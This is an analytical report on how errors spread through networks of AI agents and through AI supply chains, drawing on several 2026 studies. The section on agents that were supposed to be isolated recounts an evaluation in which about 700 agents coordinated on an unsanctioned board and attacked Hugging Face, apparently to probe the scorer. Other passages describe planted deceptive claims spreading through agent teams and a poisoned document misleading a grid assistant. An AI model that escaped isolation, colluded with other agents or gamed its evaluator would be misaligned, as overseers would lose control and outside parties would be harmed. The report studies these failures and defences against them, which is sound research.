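Researchers can build the same small network of AI agents many times, introduce the same error at a different agent each time, and count how many agents end up repeating it. No similar experiment is possible for global risks, because nobody can rerun the years from 2000 to 2012 with different links between those risks. Agent networks are therefore one of the few parts of AI risk where an experiment can test predictions made from a graph.

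These experiments use message graphs, most of which have one of three shapes. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, a central agent (the hub) exchanges messages with workers that do not read one another's messages. In a mesh, every agent reads the messages of every other agent.

Suppose one of the payment firms uses five agents arranged in a star, with one coordinator and four workers, to find out why card payments are failing. One agent wrongly concludes that the shops' terminals are at fault. The firm wants to know how much worse the error is if that agent is the coordinator rather than a worker.

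### Errors that start at the hub

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, start from the independent transmission rule. In each round, an agent that has adopted a false claim passes it to each of its readers with probability β, and drops it with probability δ. While few agents have adopted the claim, its expected spread follows

s(next) = [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(now)

where s lists each agent's probability of having adopted the claim, and A is the table of ones and zeros that records the arrows. If λ is the largest eigenvalue of A, the claim should spread at first when βλ is greater than δ.

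An error should then be most dangerous if it starts at the agent with the highest eigenvector centrality. In the payment firm's star, the coordinator scores 2 and each of the four workers scores 1. The scores of each agent's neighbours add up to twice its own score (4 for the coordinator and 2 for each worker), so λ is 2. Because the coordinator's score is twice a worker's, an error there should set off the main pattern of growth twice as strongly as an error at a worker.

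Xie and colleagues measured how errors spread through star networks of agents built with CrewAI and LangGraph, two software frameworks for running teams of agents. When the error started at the hub, the infection rate was 100 percent in both frameworks. When it started at a worker, the rate was 15.9 percent in CrewAI and 9.7 percent in LangGraph.

The eigenvector predicted the order correctly but not the size of the gap. For a hub with three workers, the team size in the paper's related runs, it gives a ratio of √3, or about 1.7. The measured ratios were 6.3 and 10.3, even though the 100 percent ceiling should have made them smaller than predicted. A simpler explanation is that the hub is a cut set, since every route between two workers runs through it. If the worker that received the planted error had adopted it in every run, at least one agent in four would have held the error and the rate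 would have been at least 25 percent. The error may therefore often have failed to take hold even at that worker. The paper does not state which language model the agents used in this comparison or how many runs it included, so the precision of the percentages is hard to judge.

The eigenvalue rule has a bigger problem with chains. To calibrate their model, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials for each shape. The eigenvalues below follow from the shapes, and the other figures are the published ones:

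| Shape | λ | Fitted β | Fitted δ | βλ − δ | Agents repeating the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | −0.005 | 92% |
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.46 | 98% |

A chain has no loops, so its largest eigenvalue is zero and the rule predicts no growth. The codeword still reached nearly every agent, because each one kept it and passed it on once. An analyst who screened agent systems by eigenvalue would class every one-way pipeline as safe. The rule is also of little use for the other two shapes, since with δ this close to zero almost any graph with a loop exceeds the threshold. Xie and colleagues describe the rule as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

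The fitted curves follow the codeword data closely, but each has two adjustable parameters and was fitted to only four points. On records from the paper's attack experiments, the typical error was much larger, about 17 percentage points.

In another test, the researchers gave the agent that started the work a plausible but outdated notice about a data source. The error spread to every agent in five of six frameworks and to 89 percent of agents in the sixth, even though the teams included reviewers. The shape of the network mainly affected when the error reached each agent. It spread one agent at a time in chains, reached all the workers in a star once the hub had adopted it, and reached every agent in a mesh within three messages.

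Networks with the same shape can also behave very differently. Xie and colleagues tested two frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, both arranged as stars, by inserting false claims designed to deceive the agents. The claims ended up in the final product in 32 to 52 percent of runs in CrewAI, depending on the task and the claim, and in 98 to 100 percent in LangGraph. Each figure comes from 60 runs. Evidently, it matters a great deal what the hub does with its workers' messages, and a message graph does not record this.

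### A graph formula and 144 cases

In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) studied the spread of values that agents express, such as support for national security, rather than factual errors. They took 56 values from the Schwartz Value Survey, a psychological questionnaire, and wrote ten yes-or-no questions for each. A language model then scored the agents' answers from 0 to 10 by how strongly they endorsed the value.

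The researchers began with a single agent that read the answers of five others, some of which they had pushed towards one extreme. An agent's susceptibility is the number of points its score moves when the average score of the answers it reads moves by one. Average susceptibility across the 56 values ranged from 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.61 for Gemma-3-27B, with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen3-8B in between. All five models are old or small by the standards of late 2026.

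Susceptibility works much like a loop gain. If agents are arranged in layers and each reads every agent in the previous layer, 94 percent of a shift should remain after three layers when susceptibility is 0.98, but only 2 percent when it is 0.28. When Liu and colleagues ran agents in such layers, shifts in the more susceptible values persisted, while those in the less susceptible ones soon faded.

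They then pushed one agent at a time in networks of six shapes, with between 4 and 11 agents, all running Qwen3-8B. The outcome was the shift in the final agents' scores, divided by the size of the push. They compared it with a formula that uses only susceptibility and the graph:

predicted shift = susceptibility × share of final agents reachable / (1 + number of agents read)

The last term assumes that the push has less effect on an agent that reads many others, because their messages dilute it. Across 144 combinations of value, network shape and position, the correlation between predicted and measured shifts was 0.34, so the formula explained about 12 percent of the variance. The correlation was 0.67 in the mesh, 0.52 in the chain and −0.23 in the star.

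The formula's treatment of hubs may explain the negative correlation. If a hub reads five workers and then writes the final answer, the formula divides the hub's predicted effect by six and leaves each worker's undivided, so it ranks the hub as the safest place for an error. Xie and colleagues' eigenvector ranks the hub as the most dangerous place, and Liu and colleagues also report larger effects from central positions. The star result is therefore evidence against this formula more than against graph predictions in general, but it is weak evidence. If the 144 cases were spread evenly over the six shapes, the star would have 24, and a correlation of −0.23 among 24 cases could easily be due to chance. Scoring the same cases with the eigenvector would be a fairer test of the two ideas.

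An average over the final agents can also hide a serious effect on one of them. In a set of 60 cases, the final agent that shifted most moved 2.4 times as far as the average one. A firm that monitored only the average could miss a large shift in the one agent whose answer a customer reads.

### When later agents correct an error

In the studies so far, researchers planted the error or the bias. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) also examined errors that arose by themselves. The researchers ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics that included photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. The agents used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Each agent read the question and all the earlier answers before writing its own. The researchers split the answers into single claims and gave each answer a hallucination score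 from 0 to 1, based on reference facts and a language model's judgment.

In the chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. The researchers also matched claims from one agent's answer to the next. The later agent corrected or weakened a claim in 54.6 percent of these transitions and amplified an error in only 7.3 percent. It dropped a claim or corrupted a correct one in another 15.2 percent.

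These figures may reflect error correction along the chain or simply the order of the models. GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for the first position to six decimal places, and Llama's equals the score for the third, so GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and Llama always third. Llama might have scored 0.272 without seeing any other model's answer, in which case the chain corrected nothing. Rotating the models through the positions would separate the two effects.

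Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the three-agent chains, while a single agent scored 0.792. An answer with fewer claims contains fewer false ones but can also leave out true ones, which is consistent with the 15 percent of claims that later agents dropped or spoiled.

Even if much of the correction was real, it is consistent with the chains in which Xie and colleagues' notice reached 89 to 100 percent of the agents. A model can recognise a false statement about DNA because it learned about DNA in training, but an agent that reads that a data source has moved has no such knowledge to check this against. In the payment firm, a worker would probably catch a false claim about how card payments work in general, but not one about what happened to the terminals that morning.

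How far a shift spreads also depends on the agents' instructions. Liu and colleagues found that, on average, only 11 to 21 percent of a shift reached the final agents in their networks, depending on the network's shape. They also ran 36 trials of a writing team in which a planner outlined an opinion piece, a drafter wrote it, and a reviser polished the text without adding claims. When they told the planner to hold a certain value strongly, the final piece scored 6.9 or 7 out of 7 for that value, compared with 3 or 4 otherwise. The value barely weakened between the outline and the final piece because neither later agent was told to question the outline.

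Xie and colleagues tried to supply the missing correction with software that sits between the agents. It splits each message into single claims, compares them with a record of confirmed ones, and sends contradicted claims back to their author. It can treat uncertain claims in three ways. The table shows how often the final product stayed free of one kind of deceptive claim, with 120 runs behind each figure:

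| Treatment of uncertain claims | Chain (MetaGPT) | Star (LangGraph) | Mesh (AutoGen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label them and pass them on | 85% | 58% | 97% |
| Check those from hubs and similar agents | 88% | 86% | 95% |
| Check all of them | 95% | 85% | 100% |

The middle row shows a direct test of using agents' positions in a graph to decide whose claims to check. In the star, checking the hub's claims did as well as checking everyone's but used about as much computation. For a second kind of deceptive claim, all three treatments scored 77 percent in the star. In the chain and the mesh, checking only the central agents used less than half the computation of checking everyone but protected the product slightly less well. The experiment did not include a comparison with the same number of checks on randomly chosen agents, which would show how much of the benefit comes from position.

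Asking each agent to review its own message before sending it kept only 32 percent of products free of the error across all settings, compared with 89 to 94 percent for the software. When the researchers left detection on but turned off the step that blocks or returns a claim, only 3 percent of products were free of the error, compared with 2 percent with no defence.

### How many links an agent should have

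Links between AI agents can spread both errors and the evidence against them. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) calculate when a network can have enough links to share that evidence without having too many to contain the errors.

The reliability figures are based on the assumption that each agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers. If each answer independently has a 65 percent chance of being right, two neighbours raise an agent's accuracy to 72 percent, and reaching 90 percent takes 16.

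For the spread of errors, they follow a false claim through four states: an agent has not met it, has received it, repeats it, or has rejected it. The branching number, counted in agents that repeat the claim, is

R = qτλ

where q is the probability that an agent adopts a claim it has received, τ is the expected number of times the claim crosses each link, and λ is again the largest eigenvalue. If every agent has *k* links, λ equals *k*. With τ at 0.12 and q at one third, R stays below 1 as long as *k* is below 25, so any number from 16 to 24 satisfies both requirements. If q is two thirds, the limit falls to 12.5 and no network satisfies both. The designer would then have to make the agents more sceptical, since rearranging the links could not help.

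Niu and colleagues simulated 21,000 cascades in networks of 32 agents and counted an outbreak when at least seven agents repeated the claim. With q at one third, outbreaks occurred in 4.6 percent of runs with 16 links per agent and in 19.6 percent with 30, so they still happened below the threshold, but less often.

The result also depends on whether new links weaken existing ones. They do if an agent has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its readers. R is then the same for every network shape, and adding links no longer makes an error more likely to spread widely. An agent that copies every message to all its colleagues can add links without weakening the others.

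In a test with real agents, the researchers connected six copies of grok-4.3 in a ring with two links per agent, a denser network with four, and a full mesh with five. They gave the agents 36 invented tasks, each with two possible answers, and made one agent start with a false claim. On average, 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 neighbours respectively adopted the claim directly. This was one third of the exposed neighbours in every network, so the number rose in proportion to the links.

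Niu and colleagues let the discussion run its full course on 12 of the tasks. On average, 20 percent of the other agents adopted the error in the ring and 33 percent did in each of the two denser networks. The figure for the full mesh is surprisingly low. All five neighbours in that network receive the claim at once and a third adopt it, after which the remaining agents hear it from several others. Under independent transmission, some of them should then adopt it too, bringing the final share well above a third. If the 12 tasks resemble the other 24, repetition persuaded almost none of the remaining agents.

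One possible explanation is that the six agents were copies of the same model. The false claim may have convinced every copy that read it in some tasks and none in the others. This would produce the same averages, but the errors would no longer be independent. The reliability calculation would then be unsound, because 17 copies that make the same mistakes are no more accurate together than one alone. Extra links would risk spreading errors without adding an independent check. The published averages are not enough to confirm this explanation, but the results for each task could be.

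### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

The experiments involved two to eleven agents, and the researchers chose every link between them. In July 2026, a much larger group of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation by OpenAI. According to METR's August 2026 report, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

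A message graph drawn from the evaluation plan would have been wrong, even if every calculation based on it was correct. It would have had 1,200 nodes and no arrows, so every agent would have had a betweenness of zero, the largest eigenvalue would have been zero, and no simulation could have produced a cascade of more than one agent.

Adding the board to the graph adds one node and up to 2,400 arrows to and from the agents. The largest eigenvalue rises to about 35 (the square root of 1,200). Every route between two agents runs through the board, so removing it would cut them all off from one another. Any of the methods described earlier would have identified the board, but only if someone had included it in the graph.

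Although an analyst could not have known about this board in advance, they could have listed every place that several agents could reach and asked whether one agent could leave something there for another to read. Each such place should be a node in the graph, with arrows marked as present only if a barrier fails. Suppose the analyst had estimated a 1 percent chance that the isolation would fail and expected 700 agents to join an attack if it did. The expected number of agents joining would have been seven, while the official graph gave zero. This rough guess would have given somebody a reason to test the isolation first.

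Even a complete message graph would not explain why so many agents joined. METR found that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. The agents in the evaluation shared that purpose, so some of the 700 might have tried something similar without reading a single message. The share that joined, 700 out of 1,200 or 58 percent, is therefore not the probability that one agent persuades another. Estimating that probability would require comparing agents that had read about the attack with agents in the same evaluation that had not.

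## Mapping dependence on AI suppliers and shared models

Companies can share a dependence that nobody has mapped. Payment firms that have no dealings with one another may still rely on the same model, cloud company or chip maker. If that supplier fails, they all fail, even though none of them caused another's failure.

### One supplier behind a hundred firms

Suppose 100 firms each have a 1 percent chance of losing their AI service in a given year. The expected number of failures is one, however the firms choose their suppliers. The chance of a large failure depends almost entirely on that choice:

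| Arrangement | Expected failures | Chance that at least 50 firms fail | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm has its own supplier | 1 | about 10⁻⁷¹ | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| Two suppliers serve 50 firms each | 1 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| One supplier serves all 100 | 1 | 1% | 1% |

The suppliers in the first two rows fail independently. Adding a second supplier makes a total failure a hundred times less likely, but it nearly doubles the chance of losing half the firms, because either supplier can now cause that. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the country can cope with half its firms out of action.

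Shared dependence is easy to overlook in past data. One supplier has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a failure, while a group of 100 separate suppliers would almost certainly have at least one failure in that time.

The last row is a common cause, like the developer's hurry in the payment example. Contagion takes time to spread through the links between firms, so someone can stop it by cutting those links or helping the first firm quickly. When firms fail from a common cause, there are no links to cut, and the first failure gives no warning of the others. Only a different supplier, or a way of working without one, would help.

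### Collecting organisations and links

To find shared suppliers, an analyst needs a dependency graph of real companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public attempt to build one. It starts from 36 developers of large models, including OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral AI. For every month since November 2022, a program searches Google for each developer's name together with words such as "partnership" or "acquisition", and collects up to 60 results. A language model reads each page twice and extracts pairs of linked organisations, the type and direction of each link, and a supporting passage.

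The raw data contain 100,079 relationships. Cen and colleagues remove people, competitors, public statements and relationships reported as ended, merge different names for the same organisation, and drop organisations that appear in fewer than three rows. This leaves 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The main types of link have very different meanings for risk:

| Link | What it records | Example from the data | What a failure at one end could do |
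|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | One organisation supplies goods, services or access | Scale AI prepares training data for Google | Interrupt the customer's work |
| Investment | Capital flows from one to the other | Amazon agrees to put up to $4 billion into Anthropic | Cost the investor money, or cut off funding |
| Ownership | One controls or acquires the other | SpaceX acquires xAI | Affect both through shared management and money |
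| Partnership | Both coordinate their work | IBM builds OpenAI's models into its consulting platform | Depends on what they share |
| Regulation | A public body oversees a company | The UK competition authority designates Google for special rules | Usually nothing immediate |

Arrows point from supplier to customer, the direction in which a failure spreads. In the hospital's dependency graph, they point the opposite way. A partnership has an arrow in each direction.

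Each link is also specific to a month. If articles in January and February both report that Microsoft supplies OpenAI, the graph contains two links. Microsoft and OpenAI have investment links in 48 months, partnership links in 47 and provision links in 39, so this pair accounts for at least 134 of the 37,472 links. The number of links therefore partly measures how often journalists wrote about a relationship.

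Combining four years of reports can also preserve relationships that have since changed. In one description in the data, Microsoft has exclusive access to OpenAI's technology, but an April 2026 article describes the partnership as no longer exclusive. An analyst who wants to know who depends on whom today should use only recent months, although stable contracts may be missing because they weren't in the news during that period.

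The links the program finds seem to be mostly correct. Cen and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen links against their sources. They confirmed 45 in full, found one with the wrong status, and could not check four, for example because the page no longer existed. The test did not cover links that the program missed.

### Which companies look important

Google has the most links and the highest betweenness. OpenAI leads on PageRank, and Nvidia has the most organisations within two steps downstream. TSMC, which manufactures chips for other companies, is not among the leaders on any of these measures in the published rankings, which list the 15 organisations with the most links.

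SpringRank places organisations on a scale from upstream to downstream so that most arrows run down the scale, even when the graph has loops. On provision links, the chip and computing companies TSMC, Groq and Crusoe rank highest, in that order, while the US government, India and Uber are near the bottom. This ranking fits the idea of a supply chain much better than a count of links does. But a high score doesn't show that customers couldn't replace a supplier, because the graph has no information about how easily Groq's customers, for example, could switch to another one.

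Cen and colleagues look for chokepoints by dividing the network into communities, groups of organisations with many links among them, and counting each organisation's neighbours in other communities. Google has 574, OpenAI 496 and Microsoft 459. The researchers conclude that the network is sensitive to the failure of such companies, but do not simulate a failure. Their measure may also add little to a simple count of all neighbours, because 55 percent of links cross between communities, so a company with many links will have many that cross.

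The communities include links of both cooperation and conflict. One contains DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and the United States, probably because the graph includes regulatory links. A failure at Huawei would be unlikely to spread to the US government through a link that represents export rules.

### Measuring concentration

Cen and colleagues measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which regulators use to assess mergers:

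HHI = Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is company i's share of the total. If *n* companies have equal shares, the index is 1/*n*, so its reciprocal gives an equivalent number of equal companies. They also use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all companies have equal shares and close to 1 when one company has nearly everything.

| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Share of the top tenth | Equivalent number of equal companies |
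|---|---|---|---|---|
| All company links | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80% | 51 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 86% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 85% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71% | 38 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 73% | 83 |

Computing and hardware are the most concentrated on every measure. The shares are based on reported links rather than sales, so a chip maker with a few enormous customers could have fewer links than a software firm with many small ones. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration.

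The search method also produces some concentration by itself. Suppose each of the 36 starting companies had 100 partners, and no partner appeared twice. Each starting company would have 100 links and each of the 3,600 partners would have one, so the Gini coefficient would be 0.49 and the top tenth of companies would have 55 percent of the links. The real figures are well above these, so the search probably explains only part of the result.

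Cen and colleagues also report that concentration is rising. Two of their three measures support this, since the Gini coefficient and the share of the top tenth have tended to rise since late 2023. The third, the equivalent number of equal-sized companies, has also risen, which means less concentration. This can happen when many small companies enter the network, because they make the distribution more unequal while the largest companies' shares shrink or are spread over more companies. For a ministry worried about losing one dominant supplier, the largest shares matter more than the Gini coefficient.

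### Money that goes round in a circle

In circular financing, company A invests in B, B invests in C, and C invests in A, or the money returns as payment for goods. Such deals could raise market values without much demand from outside the circle. Cen and colleagues give examples but do not count the cycles. In one example, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42. G42 co-founded the investment firm MGX, MGX invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

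An algorithm that used only the arrows listed for the example could miss this circle, because the arrow for cloud services runs from Microsoft, the supplier, to OpenAI, while the payment runs the other way. The algorithm could also report far too many circles, since every partnership has arrows in both directions and so forms a loop of two. An analyst looking for circular financing should first redraw all the arrows in the direction the money moves and leave out links that involve no money.

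A circle of payments on the map may not matter much. Suppose a chip maker invests $100 million in an AI firm. The firm spends $80 million of it on cloud services, the cloud company spends $50 million of that on chips, and the chip maker reinvests $10 million of the proceeds in the same firm. The loop gain is 0.1, so over repeated rounds the circle adds only about 11 percent to the original investment. If every dollar came back and the chip maker reinvested all of it, the gain would be 1, but the map would look the same.

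Even a weak circle can concentrate losses. If the AI firm fails, the chip maker loses its stake and a source of orders at the same time.

An analyst needs the size of each stake and each investor's capital to predict how far such losses would spread, for instance with DebtRank. Public reports are a poor source for both. In February 2026, 31 documents from 13 publishers covered Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI. Some described a letter of intent for up to $100 billion, which Nvidia's chief executive said was never a commitment, while others described a deal for roughly $20 billion. For an investor with $200 billion in capital, the DebtRank impact would be 0.5 with the larger figure and 0.1 with the smaller one.

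Amounts are not the only undisclosed terms in private contracts. A customer may be free to leave after a month or be required to stay for ten years. A cloud company may have promised spare capacity to one AI firm and not to another. An investment may be in cash or in computing credits that the recipient can spend only with the investor. These terms affect what happens after a failure, but articles announcing partnerships rarely cover them. The graph records that two companies have a financial tie, but anyone forecasting a chain of bankruptcies would have to find nearly all the terms elsewhere.

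### Vulnerable models

Different software products can also depend on the same model file, because developers often download finished models from Hugging Face and build them into their own software. Some model files use a format called pickle, which allows a file to run code as soon as someone opens it. An attacker who puts harmful code in a popular model could therefore reach everyone who loads it.

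Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged, most often for threats of this kind or for hidden backdoors. They searched public code on GitHub for the models' names and found 3,757 of the models (22 percent), with 21,313 mentions in 5,040 projects. Flagged models also appeared in 1,239 public web applications on Hugging Face.

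One text sentiment classifier shows how these routes combine. It appears in 449 projects and 82 web applications, and other developers have adapted it into 24 new models. They have switched only four of these to a safer file format. A warning on the original model's page does not reach the people who use the adapted versions.

It is less clear how often adapted models inherit a problem. Nguyen and colleagues found 419 models adapted from flagged ones, and the scanner had flagged 43 of these, about 10 percent. The share across Hugging Face, where the scanner had covered 1.4 million repositories by April 2025, is nearer 1 percent, so a flagged parent seems to raise the risk. But when they started from the flagged models and checked their parents, they found 57 with a flagged parent. These should be the same models as the 43, so at least one search missed some. The scanner also had not checked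 most of the sentiment model's 24 descendants.

A project that mentions a vulnerable model is not necessarily open to attack. For code in a pickle file to do harm, three conditions must all hold:

- the file contains harmful code, or an attacker can insert it
- the software loads that file, and not a safe version of the same model
- the loading function allows the code to run

The most frequently mentioned model, which illustrates the second condition, is a tiny test model that developers mainly use in automated checks of their software.

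Nguyen and colleagues examined the second and third conditions in a smaller set of 1,156 Python files, with test code removed. They identified 554 places where software loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to its particular flaw, and 553 of these lacked the necessary protection. In 261 cases, the developer had left out or switched off a safeguard that the loading function offered, and in 272 the function had none. This is strong evidence that developers rarely protect themselves at this step. However, the 99 percent figure applies only to places that already matched a relevant flaw, not to all 21,313 mentions, and nobody ran the software to see whether an attack would work.

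### Vulnerable software packages

Programs that use language models also depend on software packages, which depend on further packages. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) presents a graph of 13,486 such packages with 28,704 dependencies between them. Most packages have few dependents, but three (openai, pandas and transformers) each have more than 1,000 direct dependents.

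Hu and colleagues then took 180 known vulnerabilities and followed the dependencies outward to see how many packages lay at each distance:

| Distance from the vulnerability | Mean number of packages | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 8.3 | 3 | 59 |
| Layer 2 | 142.1 | 5 | 1,043 |
| Layer 3 | 237.8 | 31 | 580 |
| Layer 4 | 54.1 | 82 | 82 |

Half of the vulnerabilities reach five or fewer packages in the second layer, but a few hubs raise the means into the hundreds. The second layer's maximum of 1,043 is also the number of packages that depend directly on transformers, so it probably comes from a flaw in something that transformers uses. In the fourth layer, the median equals the maximum, so at least half of the vulnerabilities that get that far reach exactly 82 packages, probably the same 82 each time.

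A flaw in transformers itself, which let attackers run code through a manipulated file, had 1,336 downstream packages. Hu and colleagues call this propagation, though the flaw does not spread from package to package as a worm does. All 1,336 contain or call the same faulty code, directly or through other packages, so a single correction to transformers can remove the problem from every package that installs the new version. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, a package is at risk only if it actually uses the faulty part. The 1,336 packages are therefore places to check, and their number is an upper limit on exposure within the graph.

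The size of the graph also depends on whether it includes every version of a package or only the latest. With every version as a separate node, the graph has about 213,000 nodes. Keeping only the latest version makes the graph smaller and easier to read, but it can hide users who never updated and are therefore still exposed to old flaws.

### Backups that fail with the original

A firm that fears losing one AI provider may sign a contract with a second. If each has a 1 percent chance of being unavailable and they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.01 percent. But if half of each provider's risk comes from a shared supplier that has a 0.5 percent chance of failing, the chance of losing both rises to about 0.5 percent. That is about fifty times as high, even though each provider still has a 1 percent chance of being unavailable.

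On 18 November 2025, many users lost access to ChatGPT, Claude and other services because of a failure at Cloudflare, a company that filters and delivers traffic for a large share of the world's websites. According to Cloudflare, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a configuration file, which its systems then copied to machines across its network. The software on those machines could not handle the larger file and began to return errors. Most traffic was flowing normally again after about three hours.

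OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors with separately trained models, so an office that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT would have seemed well prepared. The office probably had no contract with Cloudflare and no reason to list it as a supplier. The outage also combined both kinds of failure. Inside Cloudflare, the faulty file spread from machine to machine, while ChatGPT and Claude failed from a common cause and did not affect each other.

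The map by Cen and colleagues could be only a first step in finding such overlaps. For example, it records that Google supplies Anthropic and that OpenAI offers its models through Google Cloud, but it doesn't show whether a customer's requests to Anthropic and OpenAI would run in the same data centre. Suppliers outside the 36 starting companies, such as Cloudflare, appear in the data only if an article about one of the 36 mentions them.

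Links also need a time scale. A cloud outage stops a service within minutes, whereas a halt in chip production might not affect existing services for months. Two AI providers that both use Nvidia's chips share a supplier, but they can still back each other up during a network failure.

In the payment example, moving firms to another model would protect them from a flaw in the first model, which is the only risk the graph covers. It would not protect them from an outage of a cloud service that both models ran on. Before paying for the move, the ministry could ask each developer to list the suppliers it could not operate without for a day, and compare the two lists.

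### AI in critical infrastructure

Power grids, hospitals and water systems have long depended on one another. AI could add dependencies that engineers' diagrams do not show. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) review research on this risk in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"). They warn that a single compromised model, library or update channel could affect many operators who consider themselves independent. Physical separation would not protect them, because the connection runs through software.

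In a hypothetical example of the danger, an electricity company uses an AI assistant during emergencies. An attacker alters a document that the assistant consults, and the assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action. A tired operator accepts the advice because it looks like normal procedure. The action stresses neighbouring systems, and other automated tools reuse the same false information, which delays the repair. The example combines a shared dependence (the document), a human failure and a physical cascade, and each would need different evidence.

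Some dependencies are hard to find even inside one organisation. Employees may use public AI tools without permission, for example to diagnose a fault, and this use will not appear in any contract or inventory. An AI bill of materials lists the models, data and software in a system and is meant to make dependencies visible, but Thapa and colleagues consider the tools for producing one immature.

Researchers have studied how AI helps attackers much more than how AI failures spread between infrastructures. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues kept, 157 dealt with new capabilities for attack or defence and only 23 with spread across systems. They call the evidence on spread "comparatively sparse" and say this is because such cascades are hard to observe. The shared suppliers are often documented, but the chain from a faulty model to a regional blackout, though plausible, is still mostly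 hypothetical.

Operators could test part of that chain themselves. In a planned exercise, a power company could disconnect from its AI supplier for an hour and record which tasks stop, which continue by hand, and which other organisations notice.

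## Testing whether the results can be trusted

A power company can test one dependence by disconnecting from a supplier for an hour, but nobody can test a whole pathway graph this way, because doing so could cause the harm they want to prevent. An analyst can instead vary the assumptions that the evidence doesn't settle, repeat the calculation and see whether the recommendation changes. The quickest of these tests takes a few minutes, while the most demanding needs years of records.

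### Removing and adding arrows

The most disputed arrow in the payment example is G→R, by which a regulator's inquiry makes the developer less hurried. If inquiries do not in fact change release dates, the arrow should go. The analyst should also try putting back H→G, by which a long loss of card payments attracts the regulator's attention. The table shows how each change affects betweenness:

| Node | Original graph | Without G→R | With H→G |
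|---|---|---|---|
| F, simultaneous failure | 21.5 | 8 | 17.5 |
| R, pressure to release | 19 | 0 | 24 |
| G, regulatory scrutiny | 18 | 0 | 24 |
| M, reliance on the model | 15 | 6 | 13 |
| D, undetected flaw | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| T, testing cut short | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| S, loss of trained staff | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| H, prolonged loss of service | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| *Number of loops* | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Removing G→R leaves no paths through R and only one reinforcing loop, between M and S. Adding H→G instead puts R and G in joint first place, ahead of F.

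A ranking fails this test if its top places depend on an arrow that the evidence leaves open, as R's place does. F's place is more stable. If the analyst removes each of the eleven arrows in turn, F stays first unless the missing arrow is one of the four connected to it.

The cut sets between R and H stay the same under both changes, because no route from R to H uses G→R or H→G. They do depend on M→F. If F and H each need only one cause, the ministry has to pay 34 million to block every route, by testing for longer and moving firms to another model. Without M→F, longer testing and staff training would block every route for 16 million. The ministry should therefore check the evidence for M→F before it argues about the regulator.

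In *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data*, Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt (2006) studied such errors in much larger networks. They took random networks of various sizes and densities and deleted or added nodes or links at random. The accuracy of the centrality measures declined smoothly and predictably as the errors increased, and the measures responded similarly. Dense networks were the most robust to every type of error except missing links, which did less damage in sparse networks. They suggest that analysts could calculate confidence intervals for centrality scores.

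This is more reassuring than R falling from second place to zero when one of eleven arrows was removed. But the result applies to random errors in random networks, whereas an analyst's errors cluster where evidence is scarce or where nobody interviewed the right expert.

Observed networks can also be more sensitive to data errors than random networks. Smith and Moody, in *Structural Effects of Network Sampling Coverage I*, simulated missing nodes in 12 observed networks and found that bias generally grew with the amount of missing data. Wang (2012), in *Measurement error in network data*, found that most kinds of error tend to distort centrality and similar measures more in networks with a few highly connected nodes and many tightly linked groups. The map of AI suppliers by Cen and colleagues has such highly connected nodes, so confidence intervals calculated from random networks would probably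 be too narrow for it.

### Changing weights and redrawing nodes

The earlier calculation favoured moving firms to another model over longer testing, because the failure probability was 0.031 with the move and 0.041 with longer testing. This assumes that the move would cut the probability of reliance under pressure to 0.3. At 0.4, the two measures would have the same failure probability, so the recommendation fails the test if the evidence cannot rule out values above 0.4.

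The analyst has to vary the uncertain numbers together, because changing one at a time can miss a reversal in which option is better. If testing removed 60 percent of flaws instead of half, the probability of failure would be 0.033, and moving firms would still be better. If moving firms cut reliance under pressure only to 0.35, the probability would be 0.036, still lower than the original 0.041 for testing. But if both were true, testing would be better, with a probability of 0.033 compared with 0.036 for moving firms.

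The result can also depend on how the analyst divides the world into nodes. In the earlier screening based on shortest paths from R to H, M scored 1, F and S scored 0.5, and T and D scored zero. If the analyst merges T and D into a single node called "poorly tested model", the route through them becomes as short as the others. The merged node and S then score one third each, while M and F tie for first with two thirds each. If the analyst instead splits M into large firms and small firms, each with the same arrows as before, both halves score 0.5, so neither ranks above F or S.

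Neither change alters any fact about the payment firms. The ranking fails this test because it moves so much when the analyst only redraws the boxes, and the ministry should not use it to choose between T and S.

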